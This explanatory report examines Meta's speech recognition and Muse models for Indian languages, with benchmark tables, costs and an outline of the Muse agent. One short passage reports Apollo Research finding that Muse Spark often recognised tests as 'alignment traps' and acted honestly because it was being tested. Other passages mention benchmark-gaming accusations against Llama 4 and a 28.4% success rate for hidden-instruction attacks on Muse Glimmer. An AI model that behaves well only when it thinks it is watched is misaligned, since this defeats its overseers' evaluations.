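I-Stem's phone line can help a caller only after software has turned her speech into text. Wang's broadest claim was that Meta's Omnilingual models can do this task, automatic speech recognition, in more than 1,600 languages. Anyone can download the models, but on recordings of Indian phone conversations, the largest one made fewer than 20 errors per 100 words in only two of 15 languages. An Indian company's system made fewer errors in all 15. The datasets Wang mentioned next contain text, not speech, so they do little to close that gap.

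### How Omnilingual ASR learns to transcribe

Recorded speech is plentiful, but little of it is transcribed because someone has to listen to each recording and type it out. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta began with 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech.

This first stage is self-supervised, meaning that the recordings themselves supply the right answers:

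1. The software divides a recording into slices of 25 milliseconds, with a new slice starting every 20 milliseconds, and turns each slice into numbers.
2. It hides some stretches of the recording.
3. For each hidden slice, the model has to pick the real one from a set that also contains 100 slices from other hidden parts of the same recording.

A model can do this well only if its parameters capture which sounds tend to follow which. It still can't produce text, because it hasn't been trained to connect sounds to letters. Meta built this part of the system, the encoder, in four sizes, with 300 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smallest can run on low-power devices.

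In the second stage, Meta attached a decoder, the part that writes the text, and trained both parts on roughly 120,000 hours of transcribed speech. It released versions with two kinds of decoder.

The simpler kind, called CTC (connectionist temporal classification), chooses a character or a blank for each slice of sound and then merges the repeats. For the Hindi word *pani* (water), it might produce "pp-aa-n-ii", which becomes "pani". The other kind resembles a language model in that it writes one character at a time, basing each choice on the sound and the characters already written. It adds 1.2 billion parameters but makes fewer mistakes. With the 7-billion-parameter encoder, it got 5.6% of characters wrong on a test covering 81 languages, compared with 7.3% for CTC.

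The larger decoder also accepts a label for the language and script. Without one, a model may recognize every word of an Urdu sentence correctly but write it in the Hindi script.

Meta released the models and code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, according to Meta's *omniASR-LLM-7B*. Meta also paid native speakers of 348 under-served languages to talk about everyday topics and published the recordings. Keren and colleagues report that health workers in Nigeria use the models to transcribe Hausa in community clinics.

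### Adding a language from a few examples

Wang said the models can adapt to a new language "with just a few audio samples", according to dig.watch's transcript. Each sample also needs a written transcription, so this works only for languages that people write.

Meta made a separate version of the model for this purpose. Each training example contained several recordings with their transcripts, followed by another recording in the same language for the model to transcribe. Because the examples came from so many languages, the model could learn the general skill of working out a language's spelling from the samples provided. A user can therefore add a language without further training.

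To test this, Meta's researchers left 32 languages out of the training data. With ten sample pairs, the model got 14.4% of characters wrong in those languages. The better of two ordinary models, which received no samples, got 26.3% wrong. When German was left out, an ordinary model wrote the question "was kommt als nächstes" (what comes next) as "vas komt als nekstes". The model given samples wrote "was komt als nächstes", which is missing one letter.

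The Decoder's *Meta's Omnilingual ASR brings speech recognition to 1600 languages* reports Meta's estimate that this method could in theory reach more than 5,400 languages. A test on 32 languages gives limited support for that estimate, particularly since the researchers had removed half of those languages from training despite having plenty of recordings of them.

A community that can transcribe a few hours of speech can get better results by fine-tuning a model. Meta's researchers fine-tuned the smallest CTC model on 7.6 hours of Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, which people also speak on the Indian island of Minicoy. The model's error rate on Dhivehi fell from 19.2% to 5.5%, about the same as the largest model's. The fine-tuning took about an hour on 32 graphics processors, which a university could rent.

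### Character error rate

The percentages above are character error rates. The formula is

CER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of wrong characters, *D* the number missing, *I* the number added, and *N* the number in the correct text.

Suppose a patient says मुझे पानी चाहिए (*mujhe pani chahie*, "I need water"). The phrase has 13 characters, leaving out spaces and counting each vowel sign separately. If the model drops the last vowel sign of पानी, it writes मुझे पान चाहिए, "I need paan", a betel leaf for chewing. One character is missing, so the character error rate is 1/13, or 7.7%. If the model also writes ज instead of झ in the first word, the rate is 2/13, or 15.4%.

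Meta's researchers set their quality threshold at a 10% character error rate, a measure they call very coarse. The betel-leaf transcript meets that threshold. If errors fell at random, a 10% rate would put at least one error in about 41% of five-letter words. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult words, so the share of words with errors is usually smaller.

Word error rate uses the same formula with whole words. The betel-leaf transcript has one wrong word out of three, a rate of 33%. Either rate can exceed 100% if the model adds enough text that nobody said.

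### How many of the 1,600 languages pass

The amount of transcribed speech available for training makes a large difference. These are the results for the largest model with the larger decoder:

| Transcribed speech for training | Languages tested | Character error rate below 10% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 hours | 249 | 236 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 | 95% |
| Under 10 hours | 546 | 195 | 36% |

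In total, 1,272 of 1,676 languages (76%) pass. Meta's headline figure of 78% covers only the 1,570 languages that the researchers could sort into 14 groups. Languages with under 10 hours of data have an average error rate of 18%, higher than the 14.4% that the few-example model achieved on languages missing from its training. The two tests used different languages and recordings, so this difference does not show that less data is better.

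The paper's results by language group are only a rough guide for India. The Dravidian group, which includes Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, does fairly well, with an average error rate of 7.3% and 18 of its 22 languages passing. The Indo-European group averages 9.1%, and 74% of its languages pass, but it combines Hindi and Bengali with Spanish and Russian.

The test behind the 78% figure is also easier than ordinary use, because it mainly covers careful speech recorded in good conditions. More than a thousand of the languages appear in MMS-lab, a collection of clear recordings by a handful of speakers per language. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that this collection largely determines the results by language, and they describe the wider dataset it belongs to as mostly religious. On the more natural speech that Meta collected for the project, the average error rate for newly added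 languages was 22.6%.

### A test on Indian phone conversations

The best outside evidence on Indian speech comes from a benchmark that Josh Talks, an Indian media company, built with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Its first results came out three days before Wang's speech, according to The Mainstream's *Global AI systems face challenges understanding Indian languages and dialects* (2026). *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers recorded unscripted phone conversations between 36,691 people, many of whom had cheap phones and poor connections, and selected 536 hours in proportion to each region's population.

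Ordinary word error rates overstate the errors in transcripts of Indian speech because many words have several accepted spellings. For example, when a Hindi speaker says "colour", it can be written as कलर or in Latin letters. The benchmark stores every acceptable spelling and counts any of them as correct.

The table shows errors per 100 words and uses the August 2026 results in Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026). Meta's system is the second version of its largest Omnilingual model.

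| Language | Meta Omnilingual | AI4Bharat IndicConformer | Sarvam Saaras v3 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI GPT Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 9.6 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Urdu | 14.8 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 20.7 | 24.4 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 27.3 |
| Bengali | 20.9 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 15.8 |
| Assamese | 23.9 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 17.0 | – |
| Marathi | 24.5 | 10.7 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
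| Bhojpuri | 26.3 | 30.1 | 17.9 | 15.3 | 31.2 |
| Punjabi | 31.8 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 12.7 | – |
| Gujarati | 31.9 | 15.5 | 9.7 | 13.4 | 26.2 |
| Kannada | 35.0 | 16.0 | 8.8 | 14.0 | 32.9 |
| Tamil | 40.6 | 16.0 | 9.1 | 11.7 | 23.6 |
| Maithili | 44.6 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 20.3 | – |
| Telugu | 48.6 | 19.8 | 13.5 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| Malayalam | 48.8 | 20.9 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 37.6 |
| Odia | 72.3 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 17.9 | – |

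Bhogale and colleagues describe 20 errors per 100 words as a common limit for practical use. Meta's model is below that limit only in Hindi and Urdu. Its simple average across the 15 languages is 33, compared with 15 for IndicConformer, 13 for Gemini 3 Pro and 10 for Saaras v3. The August table also includes *Indic-Transcribe-core*, a 25-language model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It had the lowest error rate in 14 of the 15 languages.

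IndicConformer is the fairest comparison because it is also open. Its multilingual version has 600 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Meta's largest model, but it makes fewer errors in Odia and Tamil. Meta's model does better in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, which are not among the 22 scheduled languages that IndicConformer covers.

The benchmark is independent of Meta but has ties to some of Meta's competitors. AI4Bharat, which made IndicConformer, belongs to the same institute as some of the benchmark's authors, and IndicConformer produced the first drafts of the Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili transcripts. People corrected the drafts in several rounds, but any errors they missed could favour IndicConformer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash generated many of the accepted spellings. These connections are unlikely to explain gaps as large as 72 against 12. Amazon's system, which has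 no obvious connection to the benchmark's makers, also beat Meta's in 10 of the 12 languages it covers.

The results don't contradict Meta's low error rates for Dravidian languages. Tamil can express in one word what takes several in English. For example, வரமாட்டேன் means "I won't come". It has ten characters, so getting one wrong gives a character error rate of 10% and a word error rate of 100%. The recordings also differ. Josh Talks (2026) wrote in an article on the benchmark that models that do well on academic tests do poorly with real callers.

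Meta's Omnilingual model has probably improved. Socket, a company that catalogues software packages, lists a more accurate set of Omnilingual models from December 2025. The original version made 13.7 errors per 100 words in Hindi in the April results, and the second version made 9.6 in August. But IndicConformer's Hindi error rate also fell, from 8.2 to 6.1, which suggests that changes to the scoring account for part of the improvement. Meta's error rate in Odia barely changed.

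### Dialect, noise and mixed languages

A single figure for each language hides large differences between places. In April, Bhogale and colleagues averaged four systems' results by district. They found about 4 errors per 100 words in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, and 44 in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Most districts in the Hindi-speaking north had fewer than 10, but the error rate was much higher in northern Bihar, where many people speak Maithili or Bhojpuri.

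Speech recognition may work worst for people who have moved away from their home region. Even leading systems made 55 to 65 errors per 100 words for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu. This result is tentative because the benchmark has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers, probably few of them in Tamil Nadu. If it holds, a Chhattisgarhi-speaking migrant worker in Chennai would have trouble using a government helpline that relies on speech recognition.

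Noise also raises error rates. Gemini 3 Pro made 13.4 errors per 100 words on the clearest quarter of the recordings and 23.4 on the poorest quarter. Josh Talks' detailed noise results for Hindi leave out Meta's model. In Meta's own tests, the larger decoder kept character errors at or below 10% on all but the noisiest 1% of recordings, but the test recordings came from the collections Meta had used to develop the model.

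Very short remarks are harder to recognize because they provide little context. Amazon's error rate was 10.5 for clips longer than five seconds and 18.7 for clips shorter than two seconds. This matters for phone services, where callers often answer with one word.

Code-mixing adds another difficulty. Josh Talks measured how often each system wrote an English loanword in a form that no reviewer accepted. The rate was about 10% for Sarvam's system and Gemini 3 Pro and 14% for IndicConformer. This comparison did not include Meta's model either. A system that confuses scripts can get many words wrong at once. Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) reports that Scribe, an American company's product, wrote 7% of Urdu clips in the Hindi script. Those clips contained over half of its Urdu word errors.

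If speech recognition software drops the word "not" when a patient says she is not allergic to penicillin, she may get the wrong treatment. Across eight languages, IndicConformer left out 3.9% of spoken negations and Sarvam's system left out 1.0%. A hospital should therefore check how a system handles negations, numbers and drug names as well as its overall error rate.

Other Indian projects are extending these tests. *Indic DiarBench* (Mehendale, Mehndiratta and colleagues, 2026) provides 108 hours of multi-speaker conversations in all 22 scheduled languages. The task is to work out who said what, even when people interrupt each other or switch to English. *Vividh-ASR*, a benchmark for Hindi and Malayalam, sorts recordings by how difficult the audio is rather than by subject.

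### Voice translation for every spoken language

Three separate claims about a language matter when judging Wang's forecast of live translation within a few years: a model supports the language, the model transcribes it well enough to use, and people can have a live conversation in it through a translator.

A model may support a language despite having been trained on very little transcribed speech in it. *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open model for 65 Indian languages and dialects, including many that commercial systems do not cover. For 24 of them, the training data contained less than an hour of transcribed speech. The developers partly made up for this by training the model to match recordings of people describing pictures with the pictures themselves, which requires no transcripts. They compared the model with systems from AI4Bharat, Sarvam and Google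 but not with Meta's, so it is unclear which open model is better for India's smaller languages.

Meta's model supports many more languages than it can transcribe usably. About 1,270 languages pass Meta's threshold, mostly on clear recordings. On Indian phone calls, the model meets the benchmark's limit in two of 15 languages, while Saaras v3 meets it in all 15.

The evidence on translation covers even fewer languages. Meta's researchers adapted Omnilingual ASR to translate speech in 101 languages into written English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the words and short phrases in a translation match those in a human translation. The largest model averaged 20.8, slightly below the 21.4 of SeamlessM4T, an earlier Meta model. The adapted models translated only into English text, not speech, and worked from finished recordings.

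For a Santali speaker and a Malayalam speaker to converse, a system would have to recognise both languages, translate in both directions and speak both aloud as the two people talked. Mistakes would build up from stage to stage, as in dubbing. If recognition preserved 90% of the meaning and translation preserved 90% of what remained, the listener would get 81%. With 1,600 languages, there are over 2.5 million possible translation directions, though a system could use English as an intermediate step.

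Covering "every" language is the hardest part of Wang's forecast. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and Meta included only those with an established writing system. A language that people rarely write would need a model that translates speech directly into speech, and training one would require recordings of the same sentences in two languages.

It is reasonable to expect good live translation for languages such as Hindi and Bengali within a few years, because recognition already works well and there is plenty of text and speech for training. Progress on the smallest languages depends on finding speakers and recording them, though AI can reduce the number of recordings needed, as the few-example method shows.

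### The ten-language datasets on AIKosh

Wang said the ten-language datasets would let people build AI that deeply understands "Indian languages and context". AIKosh's *Large-Scale Multilingual Training Datasets for Large Language Models* lists the languages as Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. In the 2011 census, about 88% of Indians reported one of these as their mother tongue. Urdu and Assamese are the largest languages not included.

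The collection contains 12 billion tokens of synthetic (AI-written) text in 14 datasets. Meta produced it with Sarvam AI, the Indian company behind Saaras. The files cover tasks such as reasoning, translation, summarising and computer code, in three styles: formal language, code-mixed conversation such as Hinglish (Hindi with English), and text converted between Indian scripts and Latin letters. The last two are useful because many Indians type in these styles, which are rare in textbooks.

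Sarvam AI probably shaped the project. Its *Sarvam 1* describes an earlier synthetic collection in the same ten languages, with 2 trillion tokens. Meta's collection is much smaller than that one, and much smaller than AI4Bharat's text collection on AIKosh, which has 251 billion tokens, including 17 billion in Tamil. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Meta's files contain worked tasks for fine-tuning, which requires far less data than training a model from scratch on general text.

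Models trained on these files may learn Indian languages better than Indian context. One file is named "gsm8k Train", which matches the name of a well-known American set of school math problems. A Tamil translation of a problem about dollars and baseball cards helps a model reason in Tamil, but it contains nothing about ration cards or monsoon crops. Synthetic text can also repeat the mistakes and stiff phrasing of the model that generated it.

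Few people appear to have used the collection. On 20 November 2026, AIKosh's page showed ten of the datasets, which totalled about 8.6 gigabytes and had 91 downloads between them. The largest, a 6.6-gigabyte set of reasoning examples, had been downloaded five times. The page listed the datasets as last updated nine months earlier, around the time of Wang's speech. One download can be enough to build a model that millions use, but the only model AIKosh names as trained on this data is the partners' own fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which had 23 downloads. AIKosh says the model's Indian-language skills improved but gives no scores.

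Low use of Meta's files on AIKosh may be due as much to the platform as to the files. Microsoft's *Updesh*, a collection of synthetic text in 13 Indian languages, had 54 downloads there.

The page for Meta's collection lists no licence, although the Updesh page does. AIKosh's terms allow people to reuse each dataset under its own licence, so a start-up would have to check every file before building a product on it. This would be harder for a small team of students than for a large company with lawyers.

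The files contain only text, so a model can't learn from them what Odia sounds like. For that, developers need collections such as AI4Bharat's IndicVoices, which has 12,000 hours of speech from 22,563 people in 22 languages. About 3,200 of those hours have transcripts.

### Muse Voice Transcribe

On 1 September 2026, Meta released Muse Voice Transcribe, a speech recognition model in its closed Muse Spark family. Developers pay $3 for every 1,000 minutes of audio, according to *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe* (van Weelie, 2026). The model transcribes speech as people talk, tells more than 20 speakers apart, and handles switches between languages within a sentence. 9to5Mac reported that it already powered dictation in Meta's Mac app.

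Meta trained Muse Voice Transcribe on over 70 languages but had validated only 25 at launch. iGeeksBlog's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time dictation on Mac* makes the same distinction. Five of the 25 are Indian, according to IANS's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026), which does not name them. If they are India's five largest languages, about 71% of Indians speak one of them as their mother tongue.

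The model's main new feature is what Meta calls adaptive delay. Software that transcribes live speech makes mistakes if it writes a word too early, and its text lags behind the speaker if it waits too long. In the hospital example, someone who has said "pan-" may be about to finish *pani* (water) or may already have finished *paan* (betel leaf), and the next fraction of a second of audio shows which.

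Muse Voice Transcribe processes audio in 80-millisecond pieces. After each piece, it either writes text or waits for more audio, so it can spend longer on difficult words and move quickly through easy ones. Meta trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward is an accuracy score multiplied by a speed score, so a very low score on either one keeps the reward low. For example, a transcript that scored 0.8 on both would earn 0.64, while a perfect transcript that arrived very late and scored 0.2 for speed would earn only 0.2.

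This is closer to what live translation needs than anything in the Omnilingual paper, because translation on glasses has to work while someone is speaking. But it covers far fewer languages, and because it is closed, users can't download it and fine-tune it for a local dialect. Price is a smaller obstacle, since a health helpline with 100 hours of calls a month would pay $18, or about ₹1,600 at ₹90 to the dollar. If its callers spoke Gondi or Santali, the helpline might do better to fine-tune an open model on its own recordings.

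IANS quotes Meta as saying the model ranked first for live transcription on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but IANS gives no error rates for Indian languages. Josh Talks published its August results before the model came out, so they don't cover it. A developer could measure some of these error rates by running the public portion of the Voice of India recordings through Meta's paid interface.

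## The models Meta released after the speech and where they can be used

Meta released Muse Spark seven weeks after Wang's speech and kept releasing models until November, but it does not appear to have designed any of them for India or another country in the Global South. Indians can use Muse Spark for free in Meta's apps, and developers anywhere can download and adapt a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. By 7 December 2026, Meta's personal agent, the product closest to what Wang called personal superintelligence, was available in North America, Japan, Singapore and Europe, but Indians were still on a waitlist.

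### Five tests of local fit

Wang did not define AI that suits local needs. These five tests cover most of what a user or developer would notice:

1. **Language.** The model understands and writes the languages people use, including Hindi typed in Latin letters and mixed with English.
2. **Local knowledge.** It knows local facts and customs, such as how to replace a lost ration card or what to bring to a housewarming in Kerala.
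3. **Availability.** People in the country can use it without pretending to be somewhere else.
4. **Affordability.** The price is reasonable for local incomes.
5. **Adaptability.** Local developers can fine-tune it on their own data and run it on their own machines.

A model that explains American tax deadlines in perfect Tamil passes the first test but fails the second. An open-weight model passes the fifth, but it is little use to a farmer with a cheap phone until someone builds a service on it.

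| Release in 2026 | Language | Local knowledge | Availability | Affordability | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, in Meta AI (April) | Voice replies in Hindi and Bengali | No published test | In India since May | Free | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer (August) | Training data in over 100 languages | No published test | Download | Free, but needs costly hardware | Open-weight |
| Muse, the personal agent (September) | No languages listed at launch | No published test | Waitlist in India | Free with limits; Indian prices unconfirmed | Closed |
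| Muse Wonder (October) | No published Indian-language test | No published test | Paid interface for developers | $4 per million input tokens | Closed |
| Muse Ember (November) | No published Indian-language test | Weak on general facts | Paid interface for developers | $0.10 per million input tokens | Closed |

### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April. Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026) described it as small and fast by design. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls it "natively multimodal", meaning that Meta trained it to handle images as well as text from the start. In one of Meta's examples, a pescatarian with high cholesterol photographs a spread of food, and the model puts green dots on what to eat and red dots on what to avoid.

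Muse Spark is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Longer reasoning often improves the answer but uses more computing power, a serious problem for a company that wants to serve billions of people for free. Meta therefore trained the model by rewarding correct answers and penalizing thinking time. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point and each 1,000 tokens of reasoning deducts 0.05, a correct answer scores 0.5 after 10,000 tokens and 0.9 after 2,000. On some tests, including a mathematics competition, the model first improved by reasoning for longer. The penalty then led it to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens. After that, it lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

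For hard questions, Meta added Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model work in parallel and combine their results. If eight copies each think for a minute, the user waits little more than a minute, but the model uses about eight times the computing power of a single copy. In this mode, the model scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and 38% on FrontierScience Research.

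At launch, Muse Spark was close to the best models but not among the top three. LabIndex, an unofficial tracker, lists its score as 52 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. Muse Spark used 58 million tokens to complete the tests, less than half as many as GPT-5.4. Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at coding and at long tasks that an agent does alone.

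Its best results were in health. Meta worked with more than 1,000 doctors to prepare training data, and the model earned 42.8% of the available marks on HealthBench Hard, ahead of GPT-5.4's 40.1%. OpenAI built that test from difficult health conversations, and doctors wrote the marking criteria.

Meta's announcement does not list the countries where the physicians work, which matters for the second test. A doctor in Delhi who hears about a high fever in September will consider dengue and may warn against ibuprofen, which can make bleeding worse, while a doctor in Ohio might recommend ibuprofen. An American panel could therefore give full marks to advice that could be dangerous in India.

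Apollo Research tested a version of Muse Spark shortly before launch and found that it recognised evaluations more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Its written reasoning often labelled the scenarios "alignment traps" and gave the fact that this was a test as grounds for acting honestly, which is another reason for caution about test scores. Meta found early signs that this awareness affected the model's behaviour on a few tests, none of them about dangerous abilities, and released the model.

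### The Indian rollout in May

Muse Spark replaced Llama as the model behind Meta AI. Meta brought the new model to India in May, about three months after the speech, with voice replies in Hindi and Bengali. Most Indians with a smartphone already had the assistant in WhatsApp, so they did not need to install anything. This is the clearest case of a new Meta model reaching the Global South quickly and at no charge.

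Hindi and Bengali are the mother tongues of about 52% of Indians, or about 35% if Hindi is counted more narrowly. A Telugu speaker who reads well can type to the assistant. But spoken replies matter most to people who can't read easily, and whether they can use the product depends on which two languages were chosen.

No published scores show how good the replies are in either language. Meta's April announcement covers vision, health, reasoning and safety but does not mention languages.

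### From open Llama to closed Muse Spark

Meta had released Llama models for download since early 2023, but it did not release the parameters of Muse Spark. People could use the model at meta.ai and in the Meta AI app, and Meta gave a few partners a private preview of the developer interface.

VentureBeat links the change to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025. Reviews were mixed, and accusations that Meta had gamed benchmarks led to admissions. Zuckerberg then reorganised the company's AI work under Wang. The closed release was Meta's first new model in a year, and *Life After Llama* treats it as a change of strategy.

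Meta said that existing Llama models would remain available, so anyone already running one could continue. Researchers had used Llama 3 to make a Hindi chat model with 10 billion parameters, and Sarvam AI and Meta had fine-tuned Llama 4 Scout on their AIKosh datasets. From April, local developers could no longer adapt Meta's best model in this way.

In July Meta opened the Meta Model API, a paid interface, with Muse Spark 1.1. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, this was the first time Meta had sold access to its models, and it charged less than its competitors. Quartz (2026) reported that on the same day Wang said an open-source version was in development but gave no date.

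### Later versions and Muse Wonder

Meta then released new versions roughly every month. *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (Laurent, 2026) dates version 1.1 to 9 July, version 1.2 to 5 August and version 1.3 to 2 September. Version 1.2 arrived with Muse Code, an agent for programmers. Most of the improvements Meta advertised were in coding and multi-step agent tasks, both weak areas of the April model.

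Meta said version 1.1 surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, 2026). Wang made a milder claim for version 1.3, saying "It's very competitive with frontier models" and that the improvements would help with personal agents (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full followed on 12 October. Kanchwala reports in *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* that they can take in a million tokens at once, nearly four times as many as the first Muse Spark. A feature called Active Memory carries information from one chat to the next, and Active Focus helps an agent recover from errors. Developers can buy Muse Wonder through the paid interface, but Muse Wonder Full is only for Muse Code subscribers.

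Independent scores for these models are easy to misread because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index. A model's gap to the leading model in the same ranking is more useful than its score.

| Ranking | Meta's model | Score | Leading score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 | 5 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3, highest setting | 62 | Third place | – |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2 |
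| November, new index | Muse Wonder | 44 | 58 | 14 |

24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index*, reports the September result and notes that only Meta's partners could use that setting. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gives the mid-October score, which was above GPT-6 Astra's 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index, and Meta's position got worse. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full must therefore have scored 50 or less, at least eight points behind the leader. It did come first on one of the nine tests, a test of office work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

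Wang told the summit that he thought Meta's models would push the frontier by the end of the year. In September and early October, Meta's most powerful versions came close to doing this, but most people could not use them. By November, none of Meta's models were pushing the frontier on this index.

The index is also of limited use for judging how well a model meets local needs. Coding, science and office work make up three-quarters of it, and none of its nine tests is about Indian languages or customs, so a model could score much higher without getting better at tasks such as explaining a land record in Marathi.

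### What the models cost developers

Muse Wonder is expensive for its performance. It costs an average of $6.95 per task in the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher at $1.27 per task.

Muse Ember, which Meta released in November, is much better suited to a low-income market. It scores 36, eight points below Muse Wonder, and costs $0.14 a task, about a fiftieth as much. Claude Haiku 5.5 gets the same score for $0.41 a task. Meta charges developers $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Muse Ember.

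Suppose a farm advice service in Odisha answers 10,000 questions a month, each using 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Muse Ember would cost $2 for input and $2.50 for output, about ₹400 in total at ₹90 to the dollar. Muse Wonder would cost $80 (₹7,200) for input alone. If Odia needed three times as many tokens as English for the same text, the Muse Ember bill would rise to about ₹1,200, which a small organisation could still afford.

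Meta charges $2 per million tokens for its business agent on WhatsApp, 20 times Muse Ember's input price and four times its output price. The agent comes with software that a developer would otherwise have to build and free delivery of its replies, but a firm that serves thousands of small shops might save a lot by building its own agent.

Muse Ember's weakness is factual knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, a test of facts from many fields, it answered 21.1% of questions correctly, against 34.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 50.5% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It declined to answer 64%, so it gave a wrong answer to only about 14%. For the farm service, declining to answer is better than confidently giving wrong advice about pesticide, but farmers would soon stop asking a service that usually declined. The developer would have to supply the facts, for example by having the software find the relevant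 page in the state's crop guides and include it with each question.

### Muse Glimmer and the return of open weights

Meta released an open-weight model again on 10 August, called Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model that takes text, images and video without sound. Meta made it by distillation, in which a smaller model retains some of a larger model's ability by learning to imitate its outputs.

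Meta released it under Apache 2.0, the same licence as its Omnilingual speech models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". The Llama licences required products to display Meta's branding and very large companies to ask Meta for permission. Apache 2.0 has neither condition.

Muse Glimmer is good at using tools but less strong on knowledge. The table compares it with two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6.

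| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using outside tools (MCP Atlas) | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 76.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 77.0 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 22.0 | 23.6 | 23.1 |

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* adds that the training data came from more than 100 languages. That number gives little evidence of how well the model handles any one of them, and the same is true of the 1,600 languages Meta's speech models cover. English usually dominates such data, and a model of fixed size can get worse at each language as developers add more languages. None of the published scores for Muse Glimmer comes from a test in an Indian language, so a developer choosing between it and Gemma 4 for a Kannada product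 would have to test both in Kannada.

Adapting it takes more hardware than the Ashoka researchers needed for OncoSeg. At full precision each parameter takes two bytes, so 30 billion parameters fill 60 gigabytes before any training begins. The gaming cards used for OncoSeg have 24 gigabytes each. According to Hugging Face, low-rank adaptation, the method used for OncoSeg, requires at least one 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 in practice, and retraining all the parameters requires at least eight. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a day of low-rank adaptation costs $72, or about ₹6,500, which most university departments can afford. A day of retraining the whole model costs about ₹52,000.

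Running the model afterwards can be cheaper. It takes about 15 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card or a well-equipped laptop. A district hospital could run it on its own machine and keep using it when the internet connection failed.

A hospital that did so would also be responsible for security. In a test that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4% of the time, slightly more often than against Gemma 4 and less often than against Qwen 3.6. At that rate, an agent that can both read incoming email and send email would need supervision.

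Muse Glimmer is much weaker than Meta's best models. On the day Meta released it, the company also announced that it would publish the weights of a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. This is probably the Muse Spark Open that Zuckerberg listed among Meta's models in October. In the new Artificial Analysis index, no model with published weights scored above 32, while the leading model scored 58. Developers who need to run a model themselves therefore still have to use one that is much less capable than the best, whichever company they choose.

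### The Muse agent

Muse, without a second name, is an agent that carries out tasks and runs on a Muse Spark model. Wang had told the summit about an AI that might contact venues for a party, and Muse does roughly that. Someone planning a trip from Patna to Delhi would use it like this, if it were available there:

1. The user describes the trip in the Muse app or in a WhatsApp chat.
2. Muse opens a browser on its own computer in Meta's cloud, which no other user's agent can reach, and looks for trains and hotels. It keeps working after the user closes the app.
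3. A second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet. It approves the request or asks the user.
4. Muse can log in to a website with the user's password without seeing it, because the password is in separate storage.
5. Before it buys a ticket or sends an email, Muse asks for approval. It pays with a card number that works only once.

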